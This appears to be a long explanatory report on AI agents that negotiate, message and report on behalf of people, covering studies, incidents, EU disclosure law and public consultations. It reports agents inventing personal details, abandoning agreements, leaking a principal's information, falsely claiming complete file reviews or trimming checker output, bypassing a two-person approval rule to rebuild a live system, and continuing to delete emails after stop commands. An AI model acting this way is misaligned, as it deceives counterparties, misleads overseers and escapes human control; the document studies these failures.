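| Obedience | Ask before agreeing to or sharing anything that needs approval | 2% to 23% |
| Confidentiality | Keep the principal's limit secret (one of several checks) | 2% to 80% |
| Candour | Don't ask the principal to approve an offer nobody has made | 0% to 27% |
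| Diligence | Take the matter higher when an institution stalls | 25% to 93% of stalled cases |

The best model reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality in 75% of negotiations, and the worst in 6%. A simple program did so in 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how the test worked. At least one of these breaches occurred in 48% of the deals the models reached. A principal who saw only that the agent had got a refund would not know whether it had also revealed her limit or her diagnosis.

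Agents also have trouble when a principal changes her mind. In some negotiations the simulated principal tightened her limit partway through, and 13% of the deals reached after that met her old limit but not the new one. Larger commercial models might do better. Liu tested none of them, and switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models tested.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real belongings on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent had $100 to spend and negotiated on the office chat service without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

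Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of the market, without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, which are noticeable differences given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

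The participants didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated deals by both models as almost exactly fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the middle. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models. A loss of a few dollars on a second-hand item is also easy to overlook. Larger losses might be more obvious, but people may still miss them, because outside an experiment there is no second market to show what a better agent would have achieved.

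People also wanted more than a good price. One participant asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with colleagues and did not want to look like a haggler, so an agent could represent him well even if it got a worse price. Others asked for hard bargaining, but this made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. Some agents knew too little about their principals, whose interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

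### What the other side can rely on

An agent can also mislead the counterparty about its principal's life. In Project Deal, a Claude agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog excused its late reply by saying that life had got busy "with moving into my new place". The agent had made this up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online and had stopped acting as an agent.

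A loyal agent may leave the other party less well informed even if it never lies. An agent selling a car, for example, may keep the seller's minimum price secret, as a human broker would, and the buyer has no right to know it. Better agents could therefore serve the people they act for well without improving mutual understanding.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, training agents to keep secrets did not noticeably change how often they made false or misleading statements. The researchers checked 500 replies from each model before and after training, and found such statements in at most 3.1% of replies. The tests excluded cases in which the law requires disclosure, such as telling immigration officials about earlier visa refusals. In those cases, an agent that withholds every unfavourable fact could get the person it answers for into trouble.

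Li and Shi report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". They add that Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at getting good deals.

Counterparties also need to know that an agent will do what it has agreed to do. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents played 720 games of four rounds each. The agents shared a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needed for its own projects. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither got anything.

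When their goals conflicted most, pairs of agents achieved 63% of the best possible joint result with messages and 18% without. Even so, 15.7% of rounds ended with the agents ordering too much. In about 42% of these failed rounds, an AI judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Sometimes an agent proposed a plan, then worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its proposal.

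Yao and colleagues then showed both agents in one pairing all of each other's projects before they talked. The share of rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1%, but the share with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%, even though both agents had information about what the other needed. The AI judge's labels matched human ones only moderately well. The experiment also had no human pairs for comparison, so it does not show that people would do better.

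A reply such as "Agreed, I'll take six" from these agents was weak evidence that a plan had become common ground, because the agents did not reliably act on what they had said. Chen and colleagues found that agents made the opposite mistake of treating proposals a user had ignored as settled. If the engineer's delegate and a customer's delegate agree on a delivery date, both people should check that the date is entered in the order.

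### Who decided to send the message?

Readers normally assume that a person who sends a message meant to say it. That assumption is weaker when an agent answers for them. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes an agent called Liv, which Borges built and added to nine group chats with 15 to 20 people. Liv had its own name, picture and phone number, and access to Borges's calendar and email.

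When the agent Liv wrote something, the others could not tell whether Borges had just asked for it, had given a standing instruction that led to it, or had not asked for it at all. In each case they saw an ordinary message from the same contact. In one group, Borges told Liv to sort out a venue with his friends and let him know once it was done. Liv booked one without his review, and the friends could not know whether the choice reflected his taste.

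This matters for responsibility. Suppose the engineer's delegate writes to a customer, "We can hold your order until March 20."

| How the message came about | What it tells the customer about the engineer | What she may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| She asked the agent to send it | She has decided to hold the order | The decision |
| It followed a standing instruction | She approved a general rule and may not know about this order | The rule, and leaving it in place |
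| The agent acted on its own initiative | Perhaps nothing | Giving the agent enough access to make the promise |

If the promise causes trouble, she can say the agent made it, and the customer has no way to check. Borges and Gill call this a new form of plausible deniability. It can also work against her, because others can refuse to believe her even when she is telling the truth. Credit can be just as unclear. When asked whether Borges or Liv deserved the credit for a good analysis, one group member answered "Liv".

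An agent can also reveal information when nobody is trying to extract it. A friend suggested lunch on a Friday, and Liv told the group that the day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. Borges had not approved sharing that. Liv's memory, which Borges controlled, could also store his friends' messages and photos. They had agreed to have Liv in the chat, but nobody had explained this to them.

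The agent can also be unsure who is speaking. One friend posed as Borges and tried to authorise Liv to act on Borges's behalf. Liv detected the impersonation by checking the message's metadata, the technical information attached to it. Without that check, an agent with access to Borges's email and credit card might have followed an impostor's orders, and the others would again have seen only a message from a familiar contact.

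Borges and Gill drew on chat records and 12 written interviews, and did not test how often people misjudged where a message came from. Borges built the agent, recruited his own friends, analysed the material alone and now sells a product based on Liv. His account is a good source of problems to look for but gives little evidence of how common they are. Even if his interpretation is wrong, readers still cannot tell which of the three cases applies from a message that looks the same in all of them.

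Borges and Gill propose keeping a record of how each action came about and letting the people affected see it. A delegate could also include this information in the message itself, with a note such as "She has not seen this reply" or "She approved this date". Such notes would be tedious in casual chat but worthwhile when someone is about to rely on a promise.

### What agents must disclose by law

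Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. There is a narrow exception for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must get this information clearly, from the start of the first interaction.

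The duty covers an AI agent only when it communicates with a person in a genuine two-way exchange, without a human intermediary. The following results come from applying these conditions to the examples in this section and earlier ones.

| Situation | Does this duty require telling the other person about the AI? |
|---|---|
| The engineer's delegate answers a customer | Yes, unless it is obvious |
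| The engineer sends an email that AI drafted | No, because she sends it herself |
| The manager's summariser condenses the engineer's email | No, because it does not interact with her |
| Two delegates negotiate and no person takes part | No, because the duty protects people |

Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The requirement could apply to a tool that drafts whole emails, but not to one that only does standard editing. The mark is meant for software to detect, so an ordinary reader may never notice it. Organisations must visibly label AI-written text when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

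People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act as users, but the company that provides their agent must still build in the disclosure. A freelancer who uses an agent for work counts as a professional user.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that a July 2026 law postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, until December 2, 2027. The law left Article 50 in force, apart from allowing extra time for marking. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

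The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Scheduling agents are a hard case because their providers may not know whether a person or another agent will answer. According to Conventus Law, the draft guidelines called for such an agent to identify itself wherever it could reasonably be expected to interact with a person.

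Even full compliance with Article 50 would not solve the problem in Borges's group chats, because his friends knew that Liv was an AI. A label may change how warmly people receive a message, but the customer who is promised that an order will be held until March 20 also needs to know whether the engineer has agreed to it. Article 50 does not require the agent to disclose that.

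## Who controls an organisation that communicates through AI?

The engineer's manager has the right to decide when the product launches, and everyone in the company accepts his decision as binding. This right is his *formal authority*. His *effective control* is the extent to which the outcome depends on what he wants and on what he would conclude from the facts. If AI systems choose what he sees, frame his options and word his instructions, he could lose much of his effective control while keeping all his formal authority.

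Suppose the firm uses AI at every step of the launch decision.

| Step | What happens | What the people involved miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report | An AI agent tests the product's software and tells the engineer that the tests passed | It never ran the payment tests |
| Summary | The manager's summariser writes "Launch on track for March" | The supplier may be late, and a colleague disagrees |
| Decision | His assistant asks whether to announce March 10 or March 17 | He could also wait for the supplier |
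| Instruction | He types "the 10th, unless anyone objects", and his drafter tells the press office to announce March 10 | The colleague's objection should have stopped the announcement |
| Reply | The press office's delegate answers "Confirmed" | Nobody there has read the instruction |

Nobody overruled the manager, and he could have stepped in at any point. But a much more cautious manager would probably have made the same announcement, because nothing on the screen gave a reason for caution. The choice of dates may be the hardest problem to notice, because two sensible dates look like a complete set of options, whereas most readers know that a summary leaves things out.

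### What agents leave out of their reports

The best evidence on the first step comes from software work, where researchers can compare an agent's report with a log of everything it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions. That need not be a fault, since few people want to hear about every file an agent opened. A more worrying result is that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of what they had done. The comparison was rough, because it sorted all actions into six broad types.

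AI agents sometimes give false reports of their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files for tasks such as deciding whether a payment service was ready for release. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Just over half of the reports on these incomplete reviews claimed that the agent had read everything, and more than a quarter didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. An AI judge classified the reports, and several of the models now have newer versions.

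A report can also mislead by claiming more than a real action proved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent cut a code checker's output down to a line that showed how many files were checked but not whether they passed.

A supervisor who relies on such reports may miss important facts about the work. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI readers answer 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers who had only the agents' reports got 52% right, compared with 93% for readers with the full record. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on a user's other devices, but its progress reports didn't convey this. The largest group of missing facts were those the reports mentioned too vaguely to be useful.

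When the researchers put the questions to the agents themselves, the agents answered 94% correctly. An engineer who asked about the payment tests might therefore get a good answer, but she would first need a reason to ask.

Even a complete report is no use to someone who can't understand it. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 480 replies by eight models to a simulated client. About 54% did not answer the request, were in the wrong language or relied on things the client had never seen, such as a paper the agent called "R07". After longer stretches of work, 70% failed. Reminding the models that the client hadn't seen their work made little difference. A list of what the reply had to contain reduced failures from 52% to 43% in a follow-up test, and having a second model rewrite the replies reduced them to 36%.

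People hide things from their managers too, and AI can help them do it. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra studied 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, collected by Anthropic, in *The Fabricated Front* (2026). About 30% touched on AI hiding a worker's uncertainty, and in 93% of those cases the worker caused the concealment or let it happen. An AI model classified the interviews, though its labels mostly matched the researchers' own on a sample. If the engineer asks an AI drafter to make her update sound more confident, it may remove the hesitation that would have prompted her manager to ring her.

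She may also take less care if she expects only software to read the whole update. In an online experiment, Almog, Lippman and Martin (*When an AI Judges Your Work*, 2026) found that people who expected an AI to judge their work produced more than those who expected a human judge, but the quality was lower for the same amount of work. A summariser doesn't grade anyone, so the effect on office reports could be weaker.

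### An agent that a whole team can instruct

When a team shares an agent, it may be unclear who controls it. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that Google built and more than 20 of its teams used over five months. The agent could join group chats, comment on documents, report software faults and send people private messages unprompted. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

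The teams had not decided where the agent ranked. One user compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Some colleagues disliked taking direction from it, while others wanted it to challenge them more. The agent also misjudged rank when it tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports, treating the vice-president as someone who handled routine fixes.

Users also disagreed about when the agent should interrupt. One praised it for asking two people who were dominating a 1,500-person chat to move to a side thread. Another complained that it treated a healthy debate as a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting, which one of the two colleagues then had to turn down, though neither had wanted it. A third user called the agent "the person who speaks the most who is least invited" and felt that the company had imposed it on the team.

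The people the agent disturbed were largely the ones who had to correct it. One morning, a group of developers found dozens of notifications about supposed errors in their documents, many of which were just differences between older and newer versions. When an engineering lead told the agent in a group chat to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such criticism be private in future. Another user said that the agent would agree to respond less often but that there was no way to see where it had recorded the change, so although the user had the authority to give the order, they couldn't tell whether it had taken effect.

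Each team had an administrator who chose which folders the agent could read by default, and teams could limit whom it messaged privately. Yet one user didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. The person who chooses the agent's settings may have more control in practice over a team's communication than its manager does.

The study also shows how an agent's reply can give the false impression that someone is in charge. One user said that once the agent had answered requests for help in the chat, colleagues stopped responding to them because they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem, even though the agent wasn't helping.

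Google built and studied this agent, but the interviewers had not worked on it and did not share the raw interviews with its developers. The study relied on what users said and did not measure, for example, whether people actually asked each other for less help.

### Approvals that no longer control anything

A company might respond by requiring a person to approve important actions. Amazon had such a rule in December 2025, when its coding agent Kiro tried to fix a fault. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's special access, which let it bypass the rule. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The rule and the people with authority to approve changes were still in place,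 but they didn't affect the decision.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure between people and AI. In 152 of the incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or later actions. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte charged an Australian government department A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after the report was published.

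In another 42 incidents, people noticed the problem but could not regain control by stopping the AI or handing the task to a person. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. A director at Meta who works on keeping AI under human control sent commands from her phone to stop an agent from deleting her emails, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200.

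These counts come from publicised incidents, so they don't show how often each failure happens. All 12 types of failure occurred both when people were involved at every step and when the AI worked mostly alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding an approval step is not enough, because an agent may skip the step or inherit the approver's rights, and a busy approver may accept everything.

### Who answers for the work

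Checking takes knowledge and time, for example in schools. A teacher speaks for the school, and an error in an AI-written test becomes the teacher's error once it reaches the class. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine teachers let AI draft lesson plans or help substantially with them, but none let it draft the learning objectives. They kept control by deciding what a lesson had to achieve and then checking AI's suggestions against that. The engineer's manager could similarly rule that no announcement goes out until the supplier has confirmed in writing.

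Two people can have the same formal responsibility for AI-written work but very different chances of controlling it. One teacher found that only three or four of the 12 questions in an AI-written test matched the textbook. He kept using AI, but checked its questions against the book. Another teacher, who had classes of 50 to 70 pupils, expected that colleagues who returned to a backlog of missed lessons would stop considering whether AI's effect was good or bad. Private schools gave teachers more support than government schools did.

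Farooq and colleagues also found that people took a teacher's disclosure of AI use as a sign of whether the teacher had reviewed the work. A student accepted AI's wording if it expressed the teacher's own judgement, but not if the teacher had pasted it without reading it. This is one student's view, and the researchers didn't observe the teachers at work.

If senders don't check their AI-written work, the people who receive it have to. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* defines workslop as AI-made content that looks good but lacks substance. It reports a survey of 1,150 American desk workers, run with Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that each case took about two hours to sort out. In another account of its research, which gives the sample as 1,004, BetterUp reports that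 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of non-managers.

Just under half of the workslop passed between people at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reports that 42% trusted the sender less afterwards. BetterUp sells coaching to companies, so it benefits if they worry about such problems. Respondents also had to guess which work came from AI, and bad reports written by people waste time too.

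In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) cite a similar figure of 38%, with 3.4 hours a month spent dealing with such work. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about what they valued in colleagues and AI. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools for offices. They argue that companies should design these tools as much for the people who receive AI-supported work as for those who produce it.

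A manager who does not have two hours to fix a bad report may base his decision on it anyway. He also has reason to be careful about using AI to write to his staff, because they may trust him less if they find out. One Google user in Qadri and colleagues' study thought that feedback on someone's behaviour should always come from a manager, not an agent.

### Leaders have never seen everything

Organisations filtered information long before AI. A chief executive who hears about a project through three layers of managers depends on what each of them chose to pass on. Staff may flatter their superiors or hide bad news to protect their careers. AI could let an executive search the original messages instead of relying on a deputy's account, and question an agent that has no career to protect.

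The Google study provides some support for this. A technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, and it found one that had been lost in the team's chat for a month. The lead approved it. A manager in the study liked the idea of an agent that would point out the manager's own bad behaviour when nobody on the team dared to.

But people may write differently when they know an agent is reading. Some of the Google users felt watched, and one thought colleagues might be using the team chat less. Others had moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places where the agent couldn't read them. An executive who can read everything in the main chat may therefore find less useful information there.

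Control also depends on whether AI replaces a human filter or adds another one. Suppose three deputies each give the manager an account of the launch. They may all leave things out, but one of them might mention the supplier, and a disagreement between them would give him a reason to look further. If all three use the same summariser, they may all leave out the same warning, and his control could weaken without his noticing. Reading more at first hand would strengthen his control.

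### How to tell whether control has moved

One useful measure is how often reading the original messages changes a decision. Suppose the manager makes 200 decisions from his digest. He opens the original messages for 20 of them and changes his mind on four. A researcher then shows him the originals for 60 of the other 180, chosen at random, and he changes six. If the same 10% applied to all 180, he would have changed about 18 of them, so his own checks would have caught only four of about 22. With a sample of 60, though, the true number among the 180 could easily be ten or 30.

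People tend to defend decisions they have already made, so it would be better to pick a random half of cases and give the manager the originals before he decides those. The researcher should also record how the decisions turn out, since a changed decision isn't always a better one. If the originals almost never change his decisions, the digest is probably good enough and he has lost little control by relying on it.

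Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an AI supervisor. Giving the supervisor a fact missing from an agent's reports changed its next instruction 19 percentage points more often than repeating a fact it already had. The evidence that the new instructions used the missing fact was weaker, and human supervisors might react differently.

Other steps need their own tests:

- **Options:** The assistant could recommend March 10 to some managers and March 17 to others with the same information. If most of them choose whichever date it recommends, the recommendation is making much of the decision.
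- **Instructions:** The manager could note privately what would make him call off the announcement, and the researcher could ask the press office the same question. If the press office doesn't know that an objection should stop it, his condition has been lost.
- **Corrections:** The firm could record who tries to stop an agent or change its settings, and how long each change takes to work. If junior staff make most of the corrections but only an administrator can make them last, the organisation chart is a poor guide to who controls the agent.

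## What changes when citizens and public bodies communicate through AI?

Suppose a council plans to scrap its last evening bus, and a resident writes to object. She points out that hospital cleaners take that bus home, which officials may not know. The effort she put into the letter is a sign that she cares. Somebody at the council also has to read it.

When citizens use AI to write letters to public bodies, the letters can state a case more clearly, but they no longer show that the writer made an effort, and they often take longer to read. Officials who use AI to read the letters can get a useful count of the common arguments but may miss a rare one.

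### What a letter shows

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) includes sending "costly signals" of commitment among the purposes of taking part in politics. Like a cover letter, such a signal works only while the effort is hard to fake. Forty individually written objections used to mean that at least forty people cared enough to spend part of an evening writing one.

Letters to public bodies were always a rough measure of how much people cared about an issue. The measure favoured people with free time and fluent English, and a cleaner on night shifts might care a great deal and never write. Campaign groups have also long supplied ready-made letters.

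Kumar-Banerjee (2026) explains in *Policy Squared?* that UK public bodies have no general duty to consult people. The duty arises if a statute requires it, if the body has promised to consult or has always done so, or if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. In September 2026 the government announced that it would drop "box-ticking" consultations. Its stated reason was delay, not AI, but large numbers of machine-written responses would give ministers another reason to consult less.

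| | What the resident knows and wants | How much she cares | Whether an official deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes, an official reads | Clear if she writes well | Partly visible in her effort | Yes |
| AI writes, an official reads | Often clearer, unless the AI adds errors or changes her view | Mostly hidden | Yes, but it may take longer |
| She writes, AI reads | Common points survive, rare ones may not | Hidden if officials see only a count | Only if someone opens the original |
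| AI writes, AI reads | Exposed to errors at both steps | Hidden | Only if someone opens the original |

### Letters that take minutes to write

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that British councils, courts, schools and MPs' offices were struggling with AI-written letters, a problem some call "AI clog". According to ifeng's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), an account of that report, an association of local government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times as long. The longest known complaint ran to about 200 pages. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to work out whether those letters contain a real grievance.

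A caseworker for a Labour MP said about half of the office's emails now involve AI (EconoTimes, *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, 2026). This figure can only be an estimate, since even professional recruiters couldn't spot AI-assisted cover letters.

It is less certain how far AI has increased the number of letters. London's transport authority received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak, according to ifeng. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum cites figures obtained from the main UK complaints services that show a recent upsurge in complaints, but cautions that direct research evidence on AI's part in it is limited.

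The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 in 2024. The office thinks this is partly because AI tools now suggest it to people looking for help. It opened only 77 more inquiries, 492 compared with 415. At the 2024 ratio of inquiries to complaints, the 1,226 extra complaints would have led to about 225 more. Many of the new complaints may have been weak or sent to the wrong office, or the staff may have been too busy to open more inquiries. Still, some of the extra inquiries may have helped people who would otherwise not have known where to complain.

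Complaints bodies see benefits in AI. Ombudsman Western Australia notes in *AI in complaints* (2026) that AI can make complaining more accessible, and offers a prompt that asks for a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice. Britain's Financial Ombudsman has had replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision. But it thinks AI can help people explain their complaints, particularly some vulnerable and neurodivergent customers (Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*).

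A bad letter can look as professional as a good one. A school governor quoted in The Irish Times' *Problem at work* (2025) said that convincing references to legal precedents made parents' complaints hard to ignore, although the longest complaints always turned out to be specious. While staff check such a letter, everyone else in the queue waits, including people who have written their first good letter with AI's help.

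Some public bodies have begun to limit the length of complaints or require a fixed form. A word limit seems a sensible compromise, because someone with little English can still use AI to write 300 words, but the complaint won't show how much she cares. A council could look for other signs of that, such as whether people come to a meeting, but it would miss those who are at work then, such as cleaners.

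### Respondents who do not exist

A consultation can also receive responses that don't come from real people. The clearest British case is from 2023, before today's agents, when the government consulted on its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. The health department classed more than three-quarters of almost 120,000 responses as fraudulent and excluded them (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*). Almost all of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans for disposable vapes, according to a report quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026). If officials had counted every response, support would have looked closer to 20%.

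The bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, so they needed very little writing ability. A current AI system could give each invented resident a different story about the evening bus. Officials would then have to check respondents' identities, which might deter real people who are afraid to give their names.

### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, has developed a tool called Consult to analyse them. According to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), it works like this:

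1. The AI goes through the available responses to a question and proposes a list of common themes.
2. Policy officials add, edit or remove themes, then approve the list.
3. The AI marks which of the approved themes appear in each response.
4. Officials see how often each theme came up and can open the original responses. In the tests, reviewers also corrected the AI's choices.

The evaluations compare Consult's themes with a reviewer's using an F1 score. It combines the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted (*P*) with the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found (*R*):

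F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R)

A perfect match scores 1. If Consult finds two themes, and the reviewer accepts both but adds a third, *P* is 1, *R* is 2/3 and the score is 0.8.

| Consultation | Scale | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | About 2,000 responses | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test |
| Water industry, England and Wales | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
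| Disability benefits and work | 87,738 answers, 125 reviewers | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The last two rows are weak evidence that Consult is more reliable than people, because reviewers in the benefits test saw Consult's themes before choosing their own. Suppose two reviewers each leave 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, as reviewers did in that test, and decide independently which ones to change. They will both leave the same answer unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make identical corrections, each will agree with Consult more than with the other reviewer, simply because both are editing the same draft.

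The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups on the water responses almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time (UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*). Consult had two chances to match, because agreement with either group counted. A fairer test would hide the AI's answers from the reviewers, as the Department for Transport did in one part of its evaluation of a similar tool.

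Consult's mistakes rarely changed the overall findings. In the benefits test, correcting them moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and Consult did equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people.

The AI tool had more trouble at first with responses collected through a campaign website, which included accounts of how losing a benefit would affect someone's life. Its scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42. But the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other, so people also found these answers hard to sort. A later round, with one reviewer for each answer, gave a score of 0.86.

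### Arguments that are not on the list

A correct ranking of themes shows officials which arguments are popular, but the resident's point about hospital cleaners might appear in one letter out of 2,000 and still be the best reason to keep the bus. The ranking test for the benefits consultation left out every theme found in under 5% of answers, so it could not show whether such points were kept.

The Scottish test suggests that they might not. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers used the label "Other", for a reason missing from the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes. Most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list, so the losses came largely from shortening it. In the later benefits test, reviewers found a theme missing from only 4.5% of answers.

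The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check each response. They wanted to stop checking every one, but were not ready to trust the results without any human checks. If officials check only a sample, they will probably notice a theme that Consult often gets wrong, but miss an argument that appears in only one response.

The water consultation received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through four campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) used Consult to help find themes in the open-text answers, and compared its results with human reviewers' on a sample. Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from organisations such as water companies, regulators and charities. It makes sense to give a detailed technical document more time than a campaign survey, but in a conventional analysis a team reads all the responses, so an ordinary resident's letter would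 have had at least one human reader.

Consult is still in testing on a small number of live consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027 (Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*).

Errors matter more when a summary concerns one person. Britain's Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. The department hasn't published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. Claimants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary.

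Showing people how AI has interpreted them would give them a chance to correct it. For example, a tool called Dembrane transcribes small-group discussions at public meetings and identifies themes while participants are still there to challenge those themes (Consultation Guru, *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?*, 2026).

### When AI writes the reply

Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to ifeng. A resident's AI might then expand her three sentences about the bus into four pages, which the council's AI might condense back to three sentences. If the summary matched her original message, the exchange would do little harm beyond wasting some computing power. But summarisers tend to drop hedges, and her AI may have added a complaint she never had. She also could not tell from a fluent reply whether anyone at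 the council knew about the problem she had raised.

People may also think less of a politician who uses AI to answer them. In *The Slop Gap*, an opinion piece for the group ThinkLabour, Davey (2026) notes that MPs such as Mike Reader have faced criticism for using AI to help reply to constituents. Davey sees a double standard, because AI has also made it much easier for people to write to their MPs.

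Public criticism of a few MPs doesn't show how much trust they lost. But people find an apology less warm when they know that AI helped to write it, so a hospital apologising for a death should be very careful about using AI. Someone asking when the council will empty her bins may care more about a quick and correct answer.

People may also accept AI more readily for sorting responses than for answering them. In comments published in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, members of the public described Consult's work as a simple task for AI, and one liked "the human touch, the constant checking of it". These are a few selected comments, and their approval may depend on officials continuing to check the AI's work.

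### Lazar and Cuéllar on democratic resilience

Lazar and Cuéllar consider agents that can do many tasks as well as a competent or expert person but still need people to direct them. They look for specific opportunities and hazards that designers and governments could act on, rather than predicting whether such agents will help or harm democracy overall.

Lazar and Cuéllar think AI agents could help people in three roles. As a "cognitive prosthetic", an agent could find reliable information and help someone act on her long-term goals. As a "shield", it could protect her from surveillance and manipulation. As an "advocate", it could assert her rights or represent a community group that has no staff to attend every hearing. Lazar and Cuéllar concede that advocates could also make vexatious lawsuits easier, and the 200-page complaints suggest that this worry was justified.

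The dangers come partly from who owns the agents. If people do almost everything online through agents owned by a few large companies, those companies could monitor and steer much of public life. AI companions could win people's trust and then push them towards political views someone else has chosen.

Governments could misuse agents too. Officials can now slow down or resist a leader's abusive order, but agents that simply follow instructions would remove that check. With proper safeguards, though, agents could also improve public services and help detect officials who abuse their positions.

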